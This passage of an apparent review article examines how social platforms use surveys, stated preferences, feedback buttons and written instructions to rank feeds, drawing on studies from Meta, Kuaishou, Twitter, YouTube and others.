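Surveys share a weakness with clicks, because a ranking trained on the answers to a question will favour whatever earns good answers to that question. A viewer may find a lesson on mending a tap well worth their time without wanting another. A dull video about a favourite football club can match someone's interests. Small changes in wording also matter, and workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry.

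In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), all at Meta, compared three survey questions on a large platform. They collected answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day, first from behaviour and background alone and then with one survey answer added.

| Question added | Answers | Correct predictions of next-day return |
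|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% |
| How likely the viewer is to return for more posts like this | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| How far the video matches the viewer's interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Whether the video was worth the viewer's time | 76,263 | 78.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It was most useful for distinguishing returners from non-returners among people with little history on the platform. Still, people's average answers to the other two questions within a type of content correlated at about 0.6 with their answers about returning. The intention to return was more closely related to "worth your time" for learning and do-it-yourself videos, and to interest for celebrities and fashion.

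The advantage comes partly from the question itself. Someone who already plans to open the app tomorrow may answer "likely" about almost any video. Bakhshi and colleagues controlled for past and same-day activity, but this can't remove every such difference between people. A person may also expect to return to videos they wish they could stop watching, and would give the same answer as someone looking forward to more.

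When a survey question is easy to agree with, most answers on a five-point scale are near the top. Most people may agree that a short video was worth a minute of their time, whether it was adequate or excellent. The platform has also already selected videos it predicts they will like, so few of the videos they rate are terrible. Suppose 90 percent of answers are 4 or 5. If the platform counts both as yes, its model learns to recognise the worst tenth, but to rank videos well the platform needs to distinguish good ones from very good ones. YouTube addressed this problem with a scale of mostly superlative options. A harder question can have the same effect. About 39 percent of answers to Meta's interest question are yes, so it divides videos much more evenly.

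Bakhshi and colleagues kept a balanced scale, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", but threw out the neutral answers when training their model because including them made it worse at telling yes from no. They then adjusted each video's ranking score according to p, the predicted probability of a positive answer:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus
- if p is below 0.38, subtract a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p
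- otherwise, leave the score alone

They set the upper threshold so that 80 percent of the boosted videos would get a positive answer. This is a cautious way to use an unreliable prediction, since it changes nothing where the prediction is uncertain. In a 14-day experiment, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 percent and reported content by 1.36 percent. Sessions per user, the measure of retention, rose by 0.030 percent, with a margin of error of 0.026. This effect was barely detectable, even though the question had greatly improved the prediction of who would return.

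In the 2025 version of the paper, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the method as a way to serve long-term value. They kept "Long-Term User Value" in the subtitle of the 2026 conference version but added that next-day predictions and a two-week test do not establish longer-term effects.

### Kuaishou's questionnaire

Kuaishou asks a broader question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers could answer only yes or no, and about 71 percent of the answers were yes in the commercial dataset that Zhang, Shi and colleagues used in *SAQRec* (2024). They trained a separate model on the answers, weighted to account for how likely viewers were to respond, and used its predictions as extra training labels for the recommender. In a seven-day test, this raised average watch time per user by 0.124 percent and improved the ratio of positive to negative feedback. They interpreted both results as a sign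 of greater satisfaction.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, added an "uncertain" option so that people without a clear opinion don't have to invent one. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5 percent of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2 percent of those questions, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. This gives people time to form an opinion, but it excludes videos that they skip immediately, which are probably among the worst matches. Bakhshi and colleagues included skipped videos for that reason.

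Li and colleagues wanted the ranking model to learn from each new answer as it arrived, without a separate model trained beforehand. The difficulty is that an enormous number of clicks and views would drown out the few answers. Their solution has a training loss (the quantity that training reduces) with three parts:

total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The behaviour loss trains the main model to rank videos by what people did. The survey loss trains a small side network to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. The side network takes the main model's internal description of each video as input but can't alter it, so a small number of survey answers can't destabilise the main model. The alignment loss then transfers what the side network has learned to the main model. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training chatbots on pairs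 of better and worse replies. For each pair of videos, the alignment loss pushes the main model to score the satisfying one higher, and pushes harder if the main model separates the two by less than the side network does. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the survey counts, and only the main model's score orders the feed.

The live results are similar in kind to Meta's, though the changes are mostly smaller:

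| | Meta, interest | Meta, intent to return | Kuaishou, satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Over 10 million users | 14 days | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic, two settings |
| Good survey answers | +5.4% | | +0.93% and +0.53% |
| Bad survey answers | −6.84% | | −0.65% and −1.13% |
| Activity | Total engagement +5.2% | Like rate +0.169% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |
| Retention | Up | Sessions per user +0.030% | Seven-day measure +0.042% and +0.043% |

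Li and colleagues argue that the longer viewing and app use reflect "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization". A week is too short to support that, since Facebook's ranking with fewer quality terms still looked good after a month.

### One survey as target and test

High ratings rose among viewers' answers during the Reels experiment, so the new ranking delivered more videos that people said matched their interests. If high ratings started at 39 percent of answers, a 5.4 percent increase would take them to about 41 percent.

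But the survey can't reveal a harm that its question doesn't cover. Someone who stays up until 2 a.m. watching woodworking videos can truthfully rate every video a 5. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, sleep is missing from both the objective and the review, so a better model of survey answers only makes the system more effective at optimising an incomplete objective. Using the same survey to set the objective and review the results also hides errors that come from who answers. If the new ranking drives away people who never answer surveys, the ratings won't reflect their dissatisfaction.

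*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), a later Kuaishou paper that shares most of its authors with Li and colleagues' paper, came closer to separating the questionnaire's roles in training and evaluation. The researchers trained a ranking model on predicted behaviour alone, giving more weight to pairs of videos where the signals disagreed, such as when one had a longer expected watch time and the other a higher chance of a like. They then compared the model's results with questionnaire answers and found a closer match. This is better evidence than a survey-trained model's success on its own survey, because the method needs no questionnaire data for training. However, the separation is incomplete because they also ran the method on top of Li and colleagues' model, which had learned from the questionnaire.

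Meta counts each use of the interest model that it deployed as a success because retention went up. The survey therefore has less authority than it seems to have. It influences the order of the videos, but a change must also do well on retention to count as a success. A ranking could score well with viewers by quickly showing them what they wanted, and still fail because they came back less often.

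In one of Meta's two projects, Bakhshi and colleagues found that interest answers did not help predict who would return, but in the other, ranking by predicted interest raised retention. Both results can be true, because one answer about one video may add little to a prediction about someone with a long history, while a new ranking changes every video that person sees. This is a good reason to judge a survey by experiments rather than by how well its answers predict behaviour.

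### Whether retention is evidence of lasting value

Platforms have a reasonable case for relying on retention. People can leave, so each return is a choice made with some knowledge of earlier visits. Retention covers everyone, including the large majority who ignore surveys, and it doesn't depend on how a question is worded. It also seems to rise and fall with stated satisfaction. Yu and colleagues report a strong correlation at TikTok between the share of survey answers that are "like" and the number of daily users, though they give no figure. Some of the workshop platforms' survey models also correlated with long-run retention, but others did not, depending on the question, the period and whether retention was measured in views or visits.

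But people also come back out of habit. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that showed users celebrity videos urging them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. The recommender had apparently learned that these people liked celebrities. The campaign was meant to get people to sleep, yet judged by continued use it was a success. A fall in retention after a change intended to please people is a useful warning, but a rise is weaker evidence that they are better off, especially when the change also makes the product harder to stop using.

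An independent check would use a survey question that the company had not used to train the ranking or decide whether to launch it. The company would keep a random holdout group on the old ranking for several months, then ask that group and users on the new ranking about a whole session or the past week, for example whether they had spent longer on the app than they meant to. It would also need to contact people who had stopped using the app, and to choose the question before seeing any results. Workshop participants suggested session-level surveys as a compromise between ratings of single videos, which miss cumulative effects, and measures of general well-being, which ranking hardly affects. Meta has run similar surveys, including one that asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered bullying, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days.

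Such a check needs many answers, but a large platform can get them. By the standard formula, each group needs about 6,300 answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. If Meta surveyed 10 million people, split evenly between the old and new rankings, and 2 percent responded, it would have 100,000 answers per group, enough for the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations.

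## Ranking tweets by what users say they want

A platform that surveys its own users chooses the questions and decides which results to publish. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users independently of the company. They compared the tweets in Twitter's engagement-ranked timeline with those in a chronological timeline, then simulated a third timeline ranked by the users' answers. Their audit tests whether giving people what they say they want would also make feeds less hostile, as many people hope.

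### How the audit worked

Over two weeks in February 2023, participants in the United States installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their personalised timeline. The extension covered the page while it worked, so participants didn't see the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Comparing the two timelines separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of following angry people. Each person could take part up to four times, and the study collected 1,730 pairs of timelines.

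The survey mixed both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy its author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other political side, and how it changed their view of each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it ("yes", "indifferent" or "no"). The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets' emotions, leaning and hostility. Its labels gave similar results, so the findings don't depend only on readers' partisan perceptions of the tweets.

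### What engagement ranking added

Engagement ranking showed users angrier tweets than the chronological timeline did. The anger authors expressed was 0.47 standard deviations higher, and 0.75 higher among political tweets. Hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 standard deviations higher, with 11.6 percent of tweets expressing it, compared with 8.5 percent in the chronological timeline. Readers also had a worse view of their political opponents after reading the tweets ranked by engagement.

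Users wanted the tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline about as much as those in the chronological one. Their stated preference for the ranked timeline's tweets was 0.06 standard deviations higher overall and 0.18 lower for political tweets. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1, the average answer about whether they wanted a political tweet was 0.47 in the ranked timeline and 0.52 in the chronological one, so people wanted most of the political tweets they saw in either. People use Twitter more with engagement ranking than without it, even though they say they want the political tweets it shows them slightly less.

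Like Facebook's experiments, the audit doesn't measure any change in what authors write to suit the ranking. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because people often follow accounts it has shown them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### A timeline ranked by the answers

Milli and colleagues built the simulated timeline by scoring each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to the participant's answer and keeping the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they also subtracted half a point from any tweet that expressed hostility towards the other side. The table shows how each timeline differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, except in the last row.

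| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Readers' view of their opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |
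| Share of political tweets hostile to the reader's opponents | 34% | 33% | 17% |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and partisanship. The large rise in stated preference is to be expected, since the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers that measured it.

However, the improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. This limits what any survey of readers can achieve, because even honest answers leave out the interests of the people a tweet insults.

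The half-point penalty halved the share of such attacks without selecting tweets that readers wanted less. A hostile tweet that the reader wants scores 0.5, which is still more than a tweet the reader is indifferent to, so the penalty only changes the order of tweets that got the same answer. This reduces hostility because many tweets tie. Suppose ten tweets are picked for a reader who wants 14, four of them hostile. Picking at random from the 14 would include about three hostile tweets on average, while the penalty would exclude all four. If the reader wants only ten tweets, all four hostile ones stay. A platform that ranked by the predicted probability of a "yes" would have almost no exact ties, so it would have to decide how much stated preference to give up for less hostility.

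The small pool of tweets also limits the simulation. Engagement ranking supplied half of them, so readers may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose. A platform has far more candidates, but it has to predict the survey answers that the simulation took directly from users. Its predictions are weak, so it would achieve much less of the gain in stated preference from the same pool.

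### The case for correcting behaviour with answers

The argument that stated preferences should correct revealed ones has three premises: people's behaviour in a feed is partly impulsive, what they would choose on reflection is a better guide to what they want, and surveys capture that reflection. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues, without new data, that machine learning makes impulsiveness a bigger problem. Its reasoning is that quick reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system that learns to predict behaviour will mostly learn quick reactions.

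In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out how impulsive behaviour would mislead a platform that wants to please its users but sees only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

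In their model, a person looks at one item after another. After each item, an impulsive "system 1" moves on to the next automatically with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness. Otherwise a forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item while it remains interested, and its interest survives each item with probability q. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W per item. A visit therefore begins with 1/(1 − q) items, on average, that the person wants. It continues with p/(1 − p) items that they look at only because system 1 keeps going:

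expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the expected net value is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2.0 |
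| Still more moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees the same growth in visits, from 10 items to 13, whether it has made the content more absorbing or only more moreish. If it keeps raising moreishness, p, visits lengthen until p reaches 5/6, where the net value to the user is zero. Beyond that point, the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. The platform would get little warning from retention, because each return shows only that the user's expected net value isn't negative.

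Moreishness can still be worth having if it comes with value. Suppose v = 1.5 + p. Net value then peaks when p is about 0.68, but engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.93, where net value is again zero. The platform needs evidence other than engagement, such as survey answers, to know when to stop increasing p.

This theory explains how behaviour can mislead, but it assumes, rather than shows, that reflection is the better guide, because it treats system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. The Twitter audit makes that assumption harder to accept, since readers who had time to consider each tweet still favoured their own side. On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, compared with ranking by engagement. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may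 be partly deliberate. If so, reflective answers can accurately show what a reader wants without showing what is good for political debate.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Platforms have few survey answers but plenty of behavioural data. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one trusted kind of explicit feedback, which they call an anchor, to interpret the rest of a person's behaviour. They treated whether the person values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and estimated the probability of "yes" from everything the person did. Their anchor was Twitter's "See less often" button. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

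A simplified example shows how an anchor helps. Suppose people value half of all notifications and reply to 10 percent of them. Pressing the button means that they don't value a notification, and they reply to 2 percent of the notifications for which they press it. If pressing the button is otherwise unrelated to replying, they reply to 2 percent of all the notifications they don't value. Since they reply to 10 percent overall, they must reply to 18 percent of those they do value. The probability that someone values a notification they replied to is then 0.18 × 0.5 / 0.10, or 90 percent.

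Clicks are harder to interpret because people often click to see what a tweet is about before pressing "See less often". When the researchers' model ignored this, it estimated a 32 percent chance that a user valued a notification they clicked, below the 50 percent the researchers had assumed for notifications in general. When the model included the effect of clicks on use of the button, the estimate rose to 65 percent. This full model, fitted to three days of notification data, gave 77 percent for watching a video and 93 percent for replying.

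The method replaces hand-chosen weights with estimates, but the estimates rest on strong assumptions. In one step, Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that people valued half of the notifications an algorithm had chosen and none of those Twitter had sent at random. The choice of "See less often" as the anchor matters even more. Someone who enjoys a quarrel and regrets it the next day may never press that button, so the model would treat their angry replies as signs of value. The researchers checked whether the ranking of behaviours looked sensible. They also recommended comparing the inferred values with survey answers, but did not report such a comparison.

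### Evidence from 2026

Asking people what they want is useful only if they know what they will like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender that had asked its members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for models the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the members' guesses to all the information available to the models cut the squared error by 26 percent.

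A member's guesses about other films, even similar ones, couldn't replace a guess about the film itself. This suggests a limit for survey models, which rely on answers about other items. But members had no statistically clear advantage at ordering pairs of their own films, which they got right 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the trained models. On old, heavily rated films, the models did at least as well as the members. Members also ignored 98.8 percent of the prompts.

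The study supports the premise that people can report useful information about their tastes. It provides less evidence about whether reflection should overrule behaviour, because it compares people's stated judgements with their own later ones. People also tend to think longer about choosing a film than about looking at the next tweet.

General statements of interest seem less informative than guesses about a particular film. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed six months of data from a mobile news app. For 77.2 percent of 698 readers, the category they clicked most was among the interests they had selected, but even two kinds of random matching gave 61.5 and 54.8 percent. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between readers' selected interests and their three most-clicked categories averaged only 0.23.

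Impulsive clicking is only one possible reason for the mismatch. About 65 percent of clicks came from headline sections, so what readers clicked also depended on what the app displayed there. Many readers had clicked only a few times, and the overlap was 0.31 among those with at least ten clicks. Park measured clicks and selected topics but not satisfaction, so we can't tell from the data whether clicks or selected topics were closer to what readers valued.

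*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared quick reactions with considered choices more directly. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and respond as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

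The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. Of the 38 people who passed the other screening steps, 34 had a gap. The threshold is easy to meet, because an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins. The published results cover 20 of those 34, so they describe people with a gap, not young adults in general.

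In interviews, these 20 people arranged a news feed for an imagined person. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and, unlike the stated-preference timeline in the Twitter audit, kept a mix of political views. However, the researchers had deliberately made the 15 available posts politically varied, and people may choose more even-handedly for someone else than for themselves. Four participants produced feeds that resembled an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a company would. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but failed to produce one because they didn't know which sources were reliable.

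### Whether people answer honestly

People may say they want accurate, balanced news because it is the respectable answer. On this view, clicks are better evidence of what people want than surveys are, and the young adults' coins show only that good intentions are easy to express.

The Twitter audit gives some reason to doubt this. Participants who wanted to look good would presumably have rejected insults to either side, yet attacks on their opponents were about as common in the timeline built from their answers as in the engagement timeline. Such attacks may be acceptable among their friends, though. The MovieLens guesses also show no general tendency to exaggerate, since later ratings differed from them by only 0.02 stars on average. But people have little reason to pretend when rating a film, and the members who were most certain did tend to guess too high.

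Kim and colleagues used imagined people partly to reduce the pressure on participants to give answers others would approve of. Participants don't have to defend their own habits, but the method may encourage them to describe what a person ought to read, and so give approved answers anyway.

Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Milli, Belli and Hardt decided against using Twitter's "favorite" button as their anchor because people also pressed it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They recommend judging any measure of value partly by its consequences. If more people complain or leave once a platform ranks by it, the platform should revise the measure.

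The same test can help detect insincere answers, since a feed built from them should disappoint the people who gave them. The survey-based rankings at Meta and Kuaishou increased both favourable survey answers and retention, which would be surprising if the answers were mostly insincere. But people have less reason to pretend about short videos than about political news. The audit only simulated its stated-preference timeline, so we can't tell from it whether people would have kept reading that timeline.

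## Buttons and written instructions that let users steer their own feeds

A platform that ranks by survey answers has to predict how each person would answer. A user control, such as a "not interested" button, lets people state their preferences directly and changes their own feed, so users don't have to agree on what a good feed contains. But few people use these controls, and those who do often can't tell whether anything has changed.

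### How many people use them

Cunningham and colleagues cite research from 2022 estimating that 1 to 10 percent of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed. The same year, Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones.

A comparison inside Meta suggests that contentment with their feeds is at most part of the reason people leave feed controls unused. According to a 2021 company document quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn hiding on themselves, but 35 percent left them hidden when hiding was the default. If everyone had a firm opinion and knew where the setting was, the two figures would be about the same. Roughly a third of users seem to have kept whichever default Meta set, so their inaction is poor evidence of what they wanted.

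People can also be quite active. In the same figures, about 65 percent did not leave the counts hidden, far more than the few percent who use a typical control. People may look for a setting when they miss something, but they have little reason to do so with a feed, because they never see the posts it left out.

Platforms have also made controls easier to find by introducing them to new users, prompting people during a session and putting a button on every item. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold this way. If participation started at 1 percent, a tenfold increase would still leave out 90 percent of users.

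### Whether the buttons work

Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) describes two Facebook buttons. "Show more" temporarily raises the ranking score of a post and others like it, and "Show less" temporarily lowers it. Facebook has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". The announcement doesn't specify how much the score changes, for how long, or how Facebook decides whether two posts are alike. The last of these matters most to the user, because someone who rejects a clip of a politician's speech may be tired of that politician, of politics or of the page that posted it.

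Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Almost 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined which of four kinds of feedback the button sent to YouTube. In a control group, it sent nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones volunteers had rejected. People judged the similarity of a sample of video pairs, and a model used their judgements to estimate the similarity of the rest.

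| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the most effective button prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't remove whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable objection to the measure, since a viewer who rejects one video may not mind another that a judge considers similar. But YouTube was also conceding that viewers who wanted to remove a whole topic had no button for it.

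The volunteers were willing to install a Mozilla extension, so they probably cared more about recommendations than most people do. Random assignment keeps the comparison between buttons fair, but it doesn't establish how the buttons would work for people who use YouTube differently.

### Predicting what people would dislike

A platform can make more use of a small number of button presses by training a model on them, as it does with survey answers. In 2022 Facebook added quick negative feedback, such as taps on the X in a post's corner, to its model for predicting whether someone would dislike a post, and used the predictions in ranking. People whose feeds used the predictions gave more favourable survey answers than a control group about whether posts were worth their time (up 3.3 percent), helped them understand political issues (3.9 percent) and led to useful political discussions (4.3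 percent). Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

These results are encouraging because the added signal came from buttons, while the surveys asked about other things. The gains are therefore less likely to come from training a model on the same measure used to test it. The results also contrast with the Twitter audit, where ranking posts by readers' answers left attacks on the readers' opponents about as common as before. One possible reason is that a post has to reach people beyond its sympathisers to go viral. If the model predicts that those people will dismiss the post, they will see it less often and it will spread less, even if its fans still see it.

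Facebook also combined the negative reactions to all the posts from one account, and used feedback people had given to tidy their own feeds as evidence about what everyone should see. When the reactions came from a diverse set of people, they identified low-quality content well, and survey answers about whether posts were high quality improved by more than 2 percent.

### Mass reporting and how platforms respond

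Once pressing a button affects other people's feeds, some users will press it strategically. Burrell, Kahn and colleagues found in 2019 that Twitter users reported tweets and dismissed posts to benefit themselves, their accounts or a cause.

Suppose 500 members of a campaign report a post they want to bury, and 40 unconnected people report a scam. If the platform only counts reports, the first post looks more than twelve times as bad. A cap of 50 reports per post reduces the campaign's advantage to 50 against 40. The platform can also weight each report by the user's trust score, such as the share of their past reports that reviewers upheld. If the campaigners average 0.05 and the others 0.7, the weighted totals are 25 and 28, so the scam is rated worse.

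According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have explored using such scores to decide whether to demote a post immediately or send it to a human reviewer first. LinkedIn uses reports to order the queue for human review, so a mass-reporting campaign can get a post reviewed sooner, but a reviewer still decides what to do with it.

Both defences have drawbacks. A cap treats a post that offended 50 people the same as one that offended 5,000. A trust score based on upheld reports treats the platform's past decisions as correct, so people who complain about a harm that its rules don't cover will gradually lose influence. Their feedback may be what the platform most needs to find out what its objective has left out.

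### Telling a feed what to show

Users can't express much with buttons. At the 2024 workshop, some participants thought generative AI could help by letting users describe what they want in their own words, because what people want is too varied for a fixed set of options. Others doubted that users who wouldn't press a button would write a sentence. Platforms have since built tools that take written instructions.

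Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels in December 2025 and extended it to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Users see a summary of the topics the system has inferred for them and can type in what they want more or less of, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Posts recommended because of one of these topics carry a label, such as "From Running", so users can see part of the effect.

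Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the technical change in an essay that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. Ranking systems have long represented each post as a list of numbers, with similar posts having similar lists. Language models can now describe a cluster of similar posts in words that users can read and edit, such as "men's fashion".

Facebook added its own version in October 2026. Users can write requests in ordinary language, and Meta says recommendations adapt within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). This could resolve the old button's ambiguity, since users can now explain that they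 disliked the politician rather than politics in general.

Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes how people on Threads, its text-based network, can request changes to their feeds by writing a public post that starts with "Dear Algo". Others can repost it to apply the same request to their own feeds. A private version followed in June, according to WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate*, which also describes the tools on TikTok and Bluesky. YouTube's tool creates a separate feed from a written prompt. PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* reports that it is available only in the United States, to people who keep their watch and search history turned on.

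| Tool | What the user provides | Disclosed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | Topics to see more or less of | Changes Feed, Reels and Explore together |
| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" | Topics, requests, answers to follow-up questions | Changes Feed and Reels within the session |
| Threads, "Dear Algo" | A public post | Adjusts the feed for three days |
| Threads, "Your Algo" | A private request | Adjusts the feed for one, three or seven days |
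| YouTube, custom feed | A written prompt | Adds a feed beside Home, which expires after 30 days without use |
| TikTok, "Manage Topics" | A level for each category | Adjusts the "For You" feed |
| Bluesky, custom feeds | A choice of feed | Lets the user switch to a different ranking system |

Bluesky users can choose a feed built by someone else, whereas the other tools add an input to a ranking that the company controls. The companies have disclosed little about how much that input counts. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta didn't explain how it weighs a request against other signals or handles conflicting requests. If someone asks for less celebrity gossip but watches every gossip video that still appears, outsiders can't tell whether the request or the viewing will count more.

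Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports that Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that if people engage with a lot of what they asked for, it should "teach the main algo" to keep showing it. YouTube adds videos watched in a custom feed to the viewer's history, where they may influence the ordinary recommendations. On both platforms, a stated preference applies for a limited time, and the user's behaviour then helps determine whether it lasts. This is convenient for someone who wants more basketball during the playoffs, but less useful for someone trying to break a habit, who wants the system to disregard their behaviour.

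Users of "Your Algorithm" can't ask for fewer ads, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. The launch announcements give no usage figures, but Instagram evidently wants more people to notice the feature. In June 2026, it was considering letting users pull down the home screen to open the topic list, or placing topic controls between Reels, according to *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026).

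### Asking for reflections while people watch

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. The extension asks people about their preferences as they scroll, rather than waiting for them to remember their settings, and then changes the feed without YouTube's help.

A user names a preference, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the preference into a rubric, a short list of the kinds of video it covers. Compass can also suggest a preference. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games.

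Compass applies the rubric to each video before the user reaches it. It collects the video's title, description, tags and three still images, and a second model uses these to write a new description. Compass then converts the new description and the user's preference into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. If the similarity is well above the cutoff, Compass counts the video as a match. If it is close to the cutoff, Compass asks the user whether the video fits and uses the answer to update the rubric. For example, if a user says that a clip about human culture fits "scientific fun facts", Compass expands that preference to include the humanities.

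Compass deletes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before they appear. If fewer than 6 percent of the videos over the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for suitable ones and plays and likes them in a background tab, to signal to YouTube's recommender that the user is interested in them. People already do this by hand, for example by rewatching videos. If YouTube's recommendations are slow to change, Compass inserts matching videos directly.

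Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, over ten days. They assigned participants alternately to Compass or a baseline and asked them to complete up to five half-hour sessions. Baseline users could write the same kinds of preference, but on a separate page. The baseline deleted unwanted videos continuously, but it steered YouTube only when users created a preference or pressed a button to repeat the steering.

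| Average per person | Compass (8 people) | Baseline (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Background steering runs | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that asking people in the feed matters. The seven baseline users made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot that the system existed. Compass users made 92, including 73 in the feed. They also used YouTube's like and dislike buttons significantly more, which the researchers attribute to users seeing a result, since pressing a button could prompt Compass to offer a new preference.

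The watch-time figures suggest that the preferences were sincere. On average, Compass users spent nearly one and a half times as long on a matching video as on a non-matching one, though matching videos may have been longer. Baseline users spent about the same time on both kinds.

It is less clear that reflection improved the feeds. Compass also steered YouTube far more often, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the automation. The timing suggests the automation was responsible. Compass feeds matched well from the start and stayed level, whereas many small refinements would probably have produced a gradual rise. The baseline feeds improved with each session but never matched as well as the Compass feeds.

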